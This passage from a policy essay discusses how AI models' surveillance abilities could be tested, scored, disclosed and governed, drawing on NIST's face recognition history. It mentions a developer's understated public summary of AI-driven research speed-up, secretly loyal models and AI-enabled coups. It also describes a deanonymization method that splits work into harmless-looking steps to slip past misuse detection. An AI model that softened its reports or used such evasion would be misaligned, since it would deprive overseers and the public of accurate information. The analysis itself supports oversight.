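Score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

Lower scores are better. A model that always answered "no" would score 1, and so would a model that caught every event but raised one false alarm per 1,980 uneventful sets. Like a strict threshold in crowd scanning, this scoring method favors software that raises very few false alarms.

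By August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one model, an unnamed example, which scored 0.069. If NIST applied the formula as published, the model missed about 7% of events and raised no false alarms, because even one would have added at least 0.66. That is a good result for an open-source model that NIST also tested on genome images and diagrams from quantum devices. But by the rule of three, the absence of false alarms shows only that their rate is probably below about one in 1,000. A camera that submitted a set every ten seconds could still raise eight or nine false alarms a day. NIST plans to make the task harder as models improve, according to its *AITE Overview*.

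*The TRECVid 2008 Event Detection Evaluation* (Fiscus, Garofolo and colleagues, 2009) describes a NIST test of software that detected events of interest to surveillance operators. General models can now attempt the same task.

Universities and companies have made similar tests. *SOVABench* (2026) covers searches of surveillance video for vehicles' actions. CECAS News and Notes' *VANTAGE-Bench* describes a public leaderboard at Clemson University for models that interpret footage from fixed cameras. The leaderboard began with data from the chip company NVIDIA. In one task, the model is given a box around an object in the first frame and must track the object through the rest of the video. The people filmed gave consent, and the researchers obscured their identities. General models still have difficulty with this footage, and one scored nearly 30 points lower at confirming events than on an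 ordinary video benchmark.

Models seem to be better at surveillance through text. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) showed that publicly available language models and tools are enough to link pseudonymous accounts to real people at scale.

People are already trying to use general models for surveillance. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists surveillance as one of seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and mentions systems built to identify and monitor dissidents.

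### Where the comparison with face recognition fails

The US government paid for FERET because it wanted face recognition software, but a general AI model can become good at surveillance without anyone asking for that. Anthropic wrote that any hacking skill in Claude Sonnet 5 probably came from its general capabilities instead of targeted training, and the same is likely true of skill at unmasking anonymous accounts. Companies will keep improving how well models read, search and code for ordinary customers, whether or not anyone tests the models for surveillance. A public test would therefore probably speed up progress less than BRIAR did. It would also be more valuable as a warning, because models may become good at surveillance before anyone checks for it.

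Footage from fixed cameras is a partial exception. Models still do badly on it, so a leaderboard gives developers a clear target, much as NIST's strict thresholds did for face recognition.

Purchasing rules are also less useful for controlling general models. Tampa could let a contract lapse, and Virginia could tell its police what not to buy. But a police department that already pays for a model to draft reports can ask it to search through people's social media posts without buying anything new. If the model does the job badly, the department can wait for the next version.

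A test of a general model is also harder to interpret, because the result depends on the model's safeguards, the tools it has and how hard the tester tries. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how that model's safeguards made it refuse some benchmark questions. Testers had to decide whether to count those refusals as failures or let an older model answer. A very capable model could therefore get a low score because its safeguards made it refuse questions.

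But a general model's ability to refuse is also an advantage. Face recognition software works the same way whether the user is searching for a protester or a kidnapper, while a company can train a general model to refuse the first request and help with the second.

### Scores, thresholds and ranks

Testers can publish a model's score or say only whether it has crossed a threshold. Reporting only the threshold result helps buyers less, but it can also hide important progress from the public. Between 2013 and 2018, the lowest miss rate in NIST's strict search test fell from 9.7% to 1.6%. If NIST had reported only whether any algorithm had a miss rate below 10%, the result would have been yes in both years, and outsiders would not have known about the improvement.

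A result close to a threshold is especially easy to misunderstand. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Such a speed-up matters for power as well as safety, because a company whose models do its research could pull far ahead of everyone else. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

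In August, Anthropic published a report stating that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet" by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company considered it plausible in a private version that the true figure exceeded two, and METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use that July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. "About two, and possibly more" would have been a much better public summary than "not yet".

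A tester could publish surveillance ability as a range. Bands with limits at miss rates of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% would have shown the progress in face recognition between 2013 and 2018 while hiding the tiny differences that decide who comes first.

The public doesn't need a ranking of products to know what the technology can do. Rankings mostly help buyers choose and companies advertise. NIST has sometimes limited the advertising. Its *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024*, for a test of software that detects activities in video, barred participants from advertising their standing and required them to get other participants' consent before publicly comparing results.

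Because there are only a few leading AI companies, people might guess which one did best even if a tester hid the names. But hiding them would still prevent any company from advertising an official first place.

Naming the models is more useful in a test of how often they refuse harmful requests. If one company's model helps with far more of these requests than its rivals' models, customers and legislators should be able to ask why. A repressive government could use the published names to find the model that refuses least, but it could also find that model by trying them all.

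### Feedback and secret tasks

BRIAR gave its teams detailed feedback to help them reduce their errors. A test of surveillance ability should give developers less detail. They need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold and which harmful requests got past its safeguards, but not which people the model failed to identify.

Test results that reveal a dangerous ability can lead developers to limit it. In 2025, researchers published a test of whether models could troubleshoot virology experiments at an expert level, and many leading models could. The company xAI added safeguards as a result, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*.

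Testers have good reasons to keep the tasks secret. Developers can train on public tasks, as they can with VANTAGE-Bench, so scores may rise faster than real ability. Detailed surveillance tasks could also teach people how to do surveillance. But testers can hide the tasks and still publish the test's design. NIST has always explained what its face recognition tests measure and how it counts errors, whereas the White House withheld even the metrics for its framework.

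An independent auditor should also check the hidden tasks, for the same reasons as NIST's secret photographs.

### What a result should trigger

A high score made software eligible for police use in Virginia, whereas under AI companies' safety policies a high score is supposed to lead to stronger safeguards. The companies' approach is better for surveillance because a more effective tool can do more harm if misused. For example, a legislature could decide now that once AI reaches a specified level of ability at unmasking anonymous accounts, police will need a warrant to use it for that purpose.

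It helps to decide this in advance, because people who want to use the technology will have a strong reason to dispute the result. British police chiefs, for example, gave up a fairer threshold for mugshot searches after forces complained about losing leads. A company that sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them may be similarly tempted. METR's disagreement with Anthropic is a good argument for giving an outsider a say.

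In September 2026 Anthropic described releasing one model as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, for vetted users. This arrangement is sensible if the main worry is criminals, but for surveillance it could give the strongest tools to police and intelligence agencies, which have the most power to misuse them.

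Forethought considers a powerful ability most dangerous when a single actor controls it. It recommends sharing dangerous abilities with trusted outsiders, such as auditors and representatives of both the executive and the legislature, and having several parties monitor the use of those abilities.

### Testing the use

A test of the model alone would miss much of the danger, just as NIST's scores could not show how police would act on a weak match. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems across ten stages of their life cycles and found that how people develop, deploy and operate them can enable authoritarian control. It lists symbolic safeguards among the features of such systems. A rule that an officer must review every match could be one if the officer nearly always agrees with the software.

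AI companies that run models on their own computers can see some of how the models are used, but they can count only the misuse they catch. To estimate how much they miss, a tester could adapt the method of the Logan airport trial. The tester could hire people to try to build a surveillance operation on a company's service, with consenting volunteers as targets, and count how many attempts the company stopped.

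The company might do badly on this kind of test. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* gives a pessimistic view of the chances of blocking its method, because the method breaks the work into summaries, searches and rankings that look harmless. The test also wouldn't cover models that people download and run themselves, since no company sees how they are used.

Companies need a similar test for their own staff. Forethought proposes that a designated team try, under conditions as realistic as possible, to get hold of a model without safeguards or to secretly make a model loyal to someone.

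### Separating the tester from the buyer

The Department of Homeland Security helped pay for NIST's first video test and planned to use the technology. AITE could involve buyers even more closely in testing, because organisations can supply their own data and task, and NIST will measure how well leading models perform. A hospital could check whether a model reads scans accurately, and a border agency could find the best model for watching its cameras. NIST intends eventually to accept operational data that is sensitive but unclassified.

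NIST's *FAQs* promise public results and disclaim any endorsement, as with its face recognition tests. They also say the programme will benefit the public by helping to accelerate AI innovation. That is a reasonable goal for reading genomes, but before testing a surveillance task, somebody should ask whether acceleration is desirable. An agency that wants to buy the software shouldn't decide that alone.

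For surveillance tasks, a legislature could fund the tester directly and receive the results at the same time as the police. It could still ask police which situations to test, since a tester who knows nothing about their work might measure the wrong thing.

### The case against withholding results

Publishing evidence can help the wrong people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. That concern is legitimate if faster competition makes AI more dangerous, but protecting the information also helps Anthropic commercially.

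METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether its findings depended on that material. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public learned far more from this than from NIST's 2024 video test, which has had no full report. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Other researchers can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

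The case for withholding results is weaker for surveillance ability. Secrecy may keep a result from criminals and small police forces, but the company that built the model and the government that tested it will still know. Forethought thinks the greatest risk of an AI-enabled coup comes from leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. These people are the most likely to see a secret result. A large security agency can also learn what a model can do by testing it on the agency's own footage, but voters, journalists and opposition parties usually can't run such tests.

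Secrecy can also let officials make bad decisions unchallenged, as when British police chiefs went back to the less fair threshold before the public knew about the bias.

A serious argument against official tests is that a result could show leaders a clear opportunity to seize power. Forethought suggests that leaders might consider doing so only if they saw such an opportunity. But a leader with access to the model could discover the opportunity by using it, and without a test result, the people who might stop him would not know how capable the model was.

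Forethought therefore recommends publishing information about capabilities where possible, including for models that companies use only internally. Where publication would be too dangerous, it recommends sharing the information with many of the company's employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and independent experts. This limited sharing would still leave out the people under surveillance, who can sometimes protect themselves if they know what a model can do. For instance, the researchers who unmasked anonymous accounts warned that anyone posting under a lasting username should assume that others can link it to their real identity. A dissident who reads that warning can stop using the same name everywhere.
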